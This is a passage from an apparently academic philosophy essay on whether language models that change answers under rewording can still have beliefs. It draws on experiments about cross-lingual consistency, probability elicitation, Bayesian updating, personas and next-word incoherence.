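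In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) came closer to the substitution test for belief reports. They took unfinished English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages, leaving the rest in English. They then compared each model's top predictions for the next words in the two versions. If the models treated the two names as referring to the same city, the predictions should have been much the same.

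The predictions agreed less when the other language was unlike English. In two of the three types of model tested, including the Llama 3 models, a different script made the most difference. Larger models generally did only slightly better, although none had more than about 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Training on mixed-language text, or training that explicitly matched words across languages, helped more than size. In some of the models, copying internal activity from the all-English sentence into the mixed one also brought the predictions closer together.

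Ai and colleagues cite Frege for the principle that the same references should yield the same knowledge. Frege introduced senses because this principle often fails for people, such as those who didn't know that Hesperus was Phosphorus. An English reader who can't read Tamil could not complete the sentence about Paris if its subject were in Tamil script, and nobody would call her inconsistent. The English and Tamil names have the same referent, and on the view that names contribute only their bearers, the two sentences also have the same content, but the model may not have learned that both names refer to the same city. A low score could therefore reflect ignorance of a name rather than unstable knowledge of the city. Ohmer and colleagues' design largely avoids this problem because GPT-3.5 produced the translation itself.

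### Thresholds, error costs and bets

The experiments so far compare answers directly, as if each one were the model's opinion. Smolin and Wilder instead treat each answer as an imperfect sign of an underlying degree of belief, and ask whether a single degree of belief can account for many different answers.

They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of GPT-5.6 called Luna and Terra. The models judged 500 cases in each of three areas:

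- Whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short medical and personal profile.
- Whether a certain player is a werewolf in the party game Werewolf, given a transcript of the game so far. In this game, most players try to find out who has secretly been assigned the role of werewolf.
- Whether the average response in a social science experiment is higher in one condition than in another, given a description of both.

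For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. In three of them, it estimated how likely the event was, once as a number, once on a five-point scale, and once by choosing one of five ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One of these left the model to decide when to act, and the other 12 specified when to act, using three kinds of instruction at four levels each.

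The three ways are designed to match. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, and let r be 4.

- **Threshold:** the prompt says to screen the patient if p is at least 20%.
- **Error costs:** failing to screen a sick patient is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy one. Not screening has an expected cost of 4p, and screening has an expected cost of 1 − p. Screening is better if 4p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.2.
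- **Bet:** accepting the bet gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive if p > 0.2.

In general, the matching threshold is t = 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

These prompts are meant to be equivalent, but they aren't for everyone. Someone who cares only about the average result should make the same decision in each, while a cautious person might turn down a bet that she expects to win only slightly more often than she needs to break even. Smolin and Wilder accept that different behavior in betting prompts could reflect a reasonable aversion to risk.

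### One number behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder write z for the model's degree of belief about a case. They assume that numerical probability answers scatter around z, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision prompt j, written Pr(yes), follows the rule

log(Pr(yes) / (1 − Pr(yes))) = αⱼ + βⱼ log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0.

Each case has a single z for all 16 prompts, and each prompt has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which stay the same for all cases in an area. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like these, the theory would rule out nothing, since a single number with enough digits could encode any list of answers.

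They estimated α and β from about four fifths of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and by the proportion of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

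For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation. Weaker models scored much lower. Giving each case two underlying numbers instead of one made almost no difference, nor did allowing more flexible curves. For the best models, z inferred from the numerical probability alone was over 90% as useful for predicting the other answers as z inferred from all of them.

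Smolin and Wilder also tested their predictions in new situations. They fitted a version of their theory to two of the three ways of stating when to act and predicted decisions for the third, and they did the same with the three subject areas. The theory still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation for the best models, but its predictions for weaker models got noticeably worse.

The main analysis estimates a separate threshold for each prompt, so these scores don't directly measure framing effects. If a model screens patients above 20% but accepts the matching bet only above 40%, it handles two supposedly equivalent prompts differently, yet one number still predicts both decisions. Smolin and Wilder therefore also compared the thresholds models actually used with those in the prompts, and plotted them for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Weak models used clearly different thresholds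 in the three framings, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

That is better evidence of consistency than a paraphrase test could give, because the prompts look very different and reaching the same decision from them takes some calculation. But it leaves out some failures, because Smolin and Wilder dropped a case if they couldn't read one of the model's 16 answers in the required format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for the best models, so the gap between strong and weak models might be larger than it looks.

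A model can also reach different opinions from exactly the same prompt. In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each area, then gave a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. When two wordings lead to different answers, some of the difference may therefore come from the reasoning the model happened to write.

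### Consistent answers and consistent updating

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) reach a less favorable conclusion about models' probabilities in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They tested whether a model changes its probabilities correctly when it receives evidence, and measured failure by how far the change departs from Bayes' rule. Their test did not involve rewording. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method compares the model's final probabilities with those that follow from its starting probabilities and its own estimates of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

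For example, suppose a model gives two hypotheses equal probability, and assigns some evidence a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. After seeing the evidence, it should give the first hypothesis a probability of 0.8. If it gives 0.6, its probabilities are inconsistent, even if it would give 0.6 under every wording of the question.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to take evidence into account. With some, the models updated almost perfectly, while with others they seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. Yet the rule of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks than exact calculation from the model's own probabilities. The researchers infer that those probabilities describe the world badly, in which case exact calculation from them would give coherent but poor answers.

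This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder, whose test would not detect bad updating. They show that a strong model's answers about a case mostly reflect one number, which could be wrong given the evidence. The studies agree that the results depend on how researchers obtain the probabilities. In one example from Filbry and colleagues, the correct updated probability was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 when it had to answer at once and 0.967 when it could reason first.

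Most of the evidence suggests that more capable models are more consistent. Smolin and Wilder found this for decisions, *Same Question, Different Answers* found it for paraphrases, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found it for belief updating among models trained only to predict text. Names in other languages are a partial exception, since larger models improved little on them.

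The results for GPT-5.6 are the hardest to reconcile. Smolin and Wilder found Luna and Terra among the most predictable of their nine models, while Andrews and Sarkar could make a larger guaranteed profit from both than from GPT-OSS-120B. The results probably differ because the two studies measure different things. If a model's probabilities were always 0.05 too high, it would still put every case in the right order, so its concordance would not suffer. But its probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to 1.10, and a bookmaker could take 5 cents per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for only a number about a stock's returns, whereas Smolin and Wilder told the models to give their reasoning before each answer.

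## Does sensitivity to wording disqualify a language model from having beliefs?

A language model that changes its answer when the wording changes has made an error, but people who contradict themselves also make an error and still have beliefs. Whether the model lacks beliefs depends on what belief requires. Philosophers have proposed several requirements for language models, which have quite different implications for a model whose answers change.

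### What a model would need in order to have beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. We can pay a person for good forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number a model computes, which nobody can do with a brain. One common tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and estimates whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein think that an internal representation should meet four requirements to count as belief-like:

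- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
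- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing answers. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

Each requirement is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. An answer that changes with the wording therefore counts against belief but doesn't rule it out. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either.

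They want the same reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" and for the same sentence with its halves swapped, since otherwise we couldn't say what the model believes. Another of their examples implies a stronger requirement. They would not know what to make of a model with very different beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". These sentences are true in the same possible worlds, but they differ in meaning because only the second allows for equality. It is reasonable to expect a model to get both right, but no mathematician could meet a requirement that covered every pair of necessary truths.

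A reading can also change because the probe is faulty. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein studied probes that had classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even when they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. If so, their failure is weak evidence about whether the model had beliefs.

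In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and three colleagues first ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks norms that apply to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norms apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how the model was trained. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If someone who isn't a head chef believes she is one, she has made a mistake, but she hasn't if she only imagines it. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it predicts the text well, even though much of that text is false or contradictory. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and that coherence norms don't apply to it. But developers usually train models further, and if they reward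 truthful answers, truth can become the standard of correctness for the model's internal states. Coherence norms then apply, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. On this view, a model trained for truthfulness that contradicts itself may be irrational, which requires having beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence in p, using the probabilities it gives to possible replies to "Is it the case that p?":

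credence in p = probability of assenting / (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting).

Suppose a model is asked whether p, and gives a probability of 0.54 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.06 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.40 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence in p is then 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. If it is equally likely to assent and dissent when asked about not-p, its credence in not-p is 0.5, and the two add up to 1.4. Hofweber and colleagues would count this against the model's rationality, but the model would still have credences.

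A model receives sentences, and two sentences can express the same p. If the model assents to them with different probabilities, this definition gives it two different credences in p. We would then have to pick one wording, average over several, or say that the model's credences attach to something more fine-grained than p. Utterson's credences about Jekyll and Hyde raised the same problem.

Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs by its behavior. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) statement of the view, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example that people have beliefs and desires, and apples don't, because beliefs and desires explain what people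 do but not what apples do. On this test, one changed answer is one failed prediction, and whether a model has beliefs depends on how well such predictions do overall.

### The argument from changing answers

None of these requirements makes a single changed answer decisive. The argument that would make it decisive runs as follows.

1. A belief is an attitude to a content.
2. So a believer gives the same answer to any two questions that have the same content.
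3. The model gives different answers to two questions that have the same content.
4. So the model has no belief about that content.

Two conflicting answers can't show that a model has no beliefs at all, though some people draw that conclusion. A person who gives conflicting answers about a distant digit of pi may still firmly believe that Paris is in France. To show that a model has no beliefs, we would need evidence that its answers are unstable on nearly every subject.

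Even the narrower conclusion depends on the claim that a believer always gives the same answer to questions with the same content. Suppose that a name contributes only its bearer to the content of a sentence. Then "Is Superman strong?" and "Is Clark Kent strong?" have the same content, but Lois answers yes to the first and no to the second. Without some limit, the claim would imply that she has no belief about whether this man is strong, although she would confidently expect Superman to lift a car. It would also imply that Pierre has no belief about whether London is pretty, although he praises it in French and complains about it in English.

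A Fregean can defend Lois by saying that her two questions have different contents. Someone defending a model can say the same about the two questions it answered differently. The critic then has to show that those questions have the same content, which is harder if contents are fine-grained. The critic could treat contents as coarse-grained instead, but then people with beliefs also give conflicting answers about a single content.

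The critic can respond by limiting the claim. Perhaps a believer must give the same answer only if she understands both questions, takes the content in the same way both times, and learns nothing between them. Lois and Pierre can then still count as believers, because each takes one content in two ways. But people sometimes fail even this requirement. A tired person may get a question wrong when it contains a double negative and right when it is worded plainly, and we don't conclude that she has no opinion. The limited claim describes how a careful believer answers, so someone who doesn't meet it may still have the belief and have answered carelessly.

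Having beliefs must still require some minimum of coherence. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis both held that we can't credit anyone with beliefs unless they are reasonably coherent. If a model's answers on a subject changed with every trivial change in the prompt, and nothing else it did depended on them, attributing a belief about that subject to the model would explain nothing. The argument that sensitivity to wording rules out beliefs is therefore much stronger when it rests on how often answers change, which changes in wording change them, and whether the model's other behavior changes too.

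### Which rewordings have an excuse?

People have good reasons for responding differently to some equivalent wordings, and a model may have the same reasons.

| Change in wording | What could excuse a different answer | Could the excuse apply to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| A different name for the same thing | Not knowing that both names belong to it | Yes, if the model has not learned this |
| "90% survive" becomes "10% die" | Thinking about only one of the topics | Perhaps |
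| "75% lean" becomes "25% fat" | Learning something from the speaker's choice of words | Yes, but only for some questions |
| An extra space, or answer options in a new order | Usually nothing | Hardly ever |

A model that fails when a sentence names Paris in Tamil may, like Pierre, not know that two names refer to the same city. But such ignorance does not explain every failure involving names. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein describes the reversal curse. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" couldn't say who the first woman to travel to space was. We have no reason to think that it thought Tereshkova and the first woman in space were two people. It could use the information when given the name but not when given the description, much as a person may know how to spell "dreamt" and still not find it in a word puzzle.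 This looks more like fragmentation than like Lois's ignorance. GPT-4 had the problem much less often than GPT-3.

A difference in subject matter is a weaker excuse for answering equivalent questions differently. In Berto and Özgün's example, physicians think about survival and forget about mortality. Something similar might happen in a model, because the prompt affects which of the things it has learned influence its answer. But subtracting one rate from 100% gives the other. If the model does this subtraction correctly whenever someone asks, then it has, like the physicians, overlooked something it could easily have worked out.

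Models learn from text that people wrote, so they can learn what people's word choices suggest. A model may therefore have a good reason to rate beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than the same beef labeled "25% fat", as shoppers do, but not to give a different answer about how much fat it contains.

Sensitivity to an extra space between two words has no excuse of this kind. Sensitivity to the order of answer options is a slightly less clear case, because test writers may put the right answer in some positions more often than others. An option's position would then be weak evidence, but it should matter only when the model has little idea of the answer, and it should stop mattering when the prompt says that the order is random.

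The appeal to guises works for Lois because she has only two ways of thinking of the man, and each explains many of the things she says and does. A defender of the model could insist that an extra space also changes the guise, since it can change the tokens (the pieces in which models receive text). But then every string of text would be its own guise, and even a model that answered each prompt at random could be said to have a separate, stable belief under each one. The same defense would work for anything that produces answers, such as a coin toss.

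So we need a way to count guises that doesn't depend on the conflicting answers themselves. We said earlier that a person has two guises if she doesn't take it for granted that she is thinking of one thing. Researchers can check for something similar by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether two questions mean the same. If it answers yes but then answers the two questions differently, a failure to recognize that they are equivalent can't explain the conflict. Ohmer and colleagues' test is similar because the model wrote the paraphrases itself. The check is imperfect because the model's answer about equivalence may also depend on how the question is worded.

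### What a guise explanation predicts

If a model's answers differ because it takes a content under two guises, its behavior should show three further features.

A language model's answers should be stable within each guise. Suppose we write ten questions about whether Superman is strong, then replace "Superman" with "Clark Kent" to make ten more. Lois will answer yes to the first ten and no to the second ten. If a model answers yes to five in each set, its answers are unstable, and the difference in names doesn't account for them.

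In Ohmer and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer about Olympic skiers much less often when the question was paraphrased than when it was repeated. A plain English paraphrase would not normally introduce a new guise, or way of thinking about the skiers, so here the drop in consistency counts against explaining the changed answers by a change of guise. Consistent answers to a repeated question show that a model is stable for one string, which isn't enough to show that it is stable for a guise. A better test would keep the name fixed, vary the rest of the question, and check whether the answers still depend on the name.

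A model should revise its answers when told that two descriptions refer to the same thing. Once Utterson learns that Jekyll is Hyde, he should be equally confident that each has schizophrenia. Likewise, a model that gave different probabilities for the two should give equal ones once the prompt states that they are the same man. If the probabilities still differ, the difference is not due to missing information.

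Imel and Qi's reminder that two outcomes were complementary partly tests this, although it concerned outcomes instead of names. The reminder made Gemma more consistent, as we would expect if Gemma had overlooked the connection. But it made Qwen less consistent when the prompt contained no evidence, so a missed connection doesn't explain Qwen's failure. Models also do better when they answer related questions in one conversation, but this is weaker support, because a model can fit its new answers to its old ones without learning that two names refer to the same thing. A proper test would also need a control, such as telling the model something irrelevant about Jekyll, since irrelevant remarks can change answers too.

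If guises explain a language model's sensitivity to wording, its actions should match its answers under each guise. Lois, for example, asks Superman but not Clark for help with heavy things. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities are a good guide to their decisions. But their prompts described each patient or game in the same way and varied only what the model had to do, so the finding shows that answers and decisions go together in general, not that both change with the name. To test that, researchers could describe one patient under two names and check whether the model's decision to screen changes along with its stated probability. If the probability changed and the decision didn't, that would count against the guise explanation.

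Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use suggests a way to test this inside the model. They describe experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who altered the internal activity that seemed to mark a statement as true and looked at how this affected the model's verdict. Researchers could alter this activity for a statement that uses one name and see whether the verdict also changes for the same statement with the other name. If it does, the two names probably lead to a single representation.

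### One unsteady believer, or several?

Most paraphrase experiments give the model each wording in a separate conversation. The two answers may therefore come from two different believers, in which case neither has contradicted itself. Similarly, we don't call either of two twins inconsistent when they give different answers to the same question.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, and not to a model in the abstract or a piece of hardware. He credits these entities with quasi-beliefs. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as though it had the belief. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs.

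In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider three views serious candidates. Two of them involve personas, stable characters that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be.

| View | What has the beliefs | Who answers two paraphrases in separate conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Two believers |
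| Instance-persona | A stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one persona | Two believers |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, in whichever conversation it appears | One believer, if the persona is the same |

Part of the argument for the virtual instance comes from how models work. As a model processes each word, it stores intermediate results that it uses for later words. For example, when Claude wrote a rhyming line that ended in "rabbit", researchers could detect a representation of that word before the line began, and it influenced the words leading up to it. These stored results carry over from one part of a conversation to the next, but normally not to other conversations.

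Whether conflicting answers can be attributed to different believers depends on which view of the believer is right. On the model-persona view, the helpful assistant who answers one paraphrase today is the same believer who answers another tomorrow, so conflicting answers would still make that believer inconsistent.

Personas could explain some effects of wording. Beckmann and Butlin report evidence that the internal direction that marks a claim as true or false depends on the persona. A prompt that pushes a model out of its usual character might therefore get a different answer because, on either persona view, a different believer is answering. An ordinary paraphrase is unlikely to have this effect, since even asking a model to play a historical figure seems to leave its representations of truth largely intact.

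The appeal to different believers also has drawbacks. If each conversation contains one question, each believer gives one answer and can't contradict itself, however erratic the model is. This avoids the charge of inconsistency as easily as treating every string as a guise does. Beckmann and Butlin say that Goldstein and Lederman want to identify believers whose behavior we can predict without dividing the system too finely. A believer that exists for one answer gives us little to predict. We would still have to explain why two believers with the same training and the same information disagree.

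Smolin and Wilder used a model's answers in one conversation to predict its answers in another conversation about the same case. Their predictions were generally better, sometimes by a lot, when the two conversations shared a piece of reasoning, but they usually had some success even when the reasoning was different. Separate conversations with one model therefore seem to share many opinions, while some opinions belong to the conversation in which the model formed them.

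Another possibility is that there is one believer in one state, and each answer is an imperfect reading of it. Smolin and Wilder's theory treats answers this way. We can separate this explanation from the others by putting several wordings, under both names, to a model in several conversations:

- If the names bring up different guises, the answers should fall into two groups, one for each name.
- If the answers are noisy readings of one state, they should scatter around a single value whichever name we use, and averaging more of them should give a steadier estimate.
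- If the conversations contain different believers, answers to different wordings should agree within a conversation and differ between conversations.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they do not all predict the same thing, so a defender of the model can't switch between them whenever one fails. Agreement between answers within a conversation might only show that the model copied its earlier answer.

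An appeal to noise has limits too. If the answers scatter so widely that their average doesn't help us predict what the model will say or do next, there is no point in calling the average a belief. Smolin and Wilder still think we can usefully credit weaker models with degrees of belief, because these models' decisions vary systematically with the inferred state, although the models don't convert that state into numbers and actions consistently.

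Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. One reason for doubt is that developers train models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that this gives the models' behavior a competing explanation that animals' behavior lacks, since an animal in pain has not learned its behavior by imitating other animals in pain. If this is a reason to doubt that models have beliefs, it applies equally to a model whose answers never change with the wording. Most interpretationists would presumably reply that it doesn't matter how a system came to behave like a believer.

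### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein argues that the way language models work guarantees incoherent answers. A model's answers can be incoherent even if its probabilities are coherent, whether it always picks the most probable next word or picks at random.

Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

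| Hypothesis | Probability the model gives it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If we ask how likely A is, the most probable answer is 30%, because each hypothesis gives a different figure and the first hypothesis is the most probable. For the same reason, the model outputs 40% for B. But two of the hypotheses, with a combined probability of 0.6, give 30% for "A or B", so the model outputs 30% for that too. To be consistent with its answers for A and B, it should have output their sum, 70%.

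If the model bets on these figures, it will buy a $100 bet on A for $30, buy one on B for $40, and sell one on A or B for $30. The payouts cancel out and it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses, giving A a probability of 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, B 25%, and A or B 46%, which is the sum of the other two.

Choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 to each of the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Then A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, each with probability 0.6. A model that always gives the more probable answer will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so someone could charge it for a series of trades that returns it to the option it started with.

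This argument doesn't imply that answers will change with the wording. Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities depend only on what the sentences mean. If so, two wordings of one question have the same most probable answer, and a model that always picks the most probable answer will answer both alike. The probabilities it gives for an event and its opposite will also add up to one. Qwen's answers to Imel and Qi's questions didn't add up to one, so they must have a different cause. A model that picks its answers at random can answer two wordings differently, but it can also give different answers to the same question asked twice.

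The incoherence is also avoidable. If the model gave more than half of its probability to one hypothesis, its most probable answer would always be the one that hypothesis implies, so its answers would be coherent. A model could also work out the average first and then be almost certain that the next words should be "21%". Goldstein considers a version of this and thinks training discourages it, because a model learns to predict varied text by spreading its probability over many continuations. But some models now come close to coherence, as GPT-OSS-120B did in Andrews and Sarkar's betting test, even though it answered each question in a separate conversation.

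Even if Goldstein is right that no next-word predictor can be ideally rational, some might still have beliefs. He agrees that requiring full obedience to decision theory is probably too strict, since people may have circular preferences too. His case against belief depends on how we explain failures of rationality. When people are incoherent, we can usually still explain what they do by their beliefs and desires, plus some noise or a particular bias. He thinks we can better explain a language model's failures by saying that it follows its probabilities for the next word.

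But we can't use that explanation to predict which answer a model will give unless we also know the probabilities, and we usually have to run the model to find them. Smolin and Wilder could predict a strong model's decisions from one number they inferred from its other answers. Both explanations can be correct, just as we can explain a person's behavior by her beliefs and also by what happens in her brain.

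Goldstein also doubts that a model whose answers are incoherent could have hidden beliefs. Beliefs normally combine with desires to produce actions, but a model's choice of words is based on their probability, not on any desires. To illustrate how beliefs could be hidden, he imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its probabilities for the next word. Her friends outside can't work out what she believes from the bets the model accepts, because those bets are incoherent. She can still try to send them a message, for instance by making the first letters of the bets spell "help". Goldstein has no evidence that real models contain anything like her, but she clearly has beliefs. So incoherent answers can't by themselves prove that a model contains no beliefs, though they may leave us without any evidence that it does.

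Goldstein's argument applies mainly to answers from separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model that has said that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, where the two are mutually exclusive, can use those answers to conclude that "A or B" is 70% likely. Goldstein therefore allows that each conversation might produce its own coherent agent even if the model as a whole is not one. He compares this to a person who would make circular choices but sticks to her earlier ones when she remembers them.

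He leaves open how much coherence belief requires. He suggests measuring how often models are incoherent, and says matching the human rate might be enough for a model to fit our ordinary idea of a believer. For a fair comparison with models questioned in separate conversations, people would have to answer each question without remembering their earlier answers.
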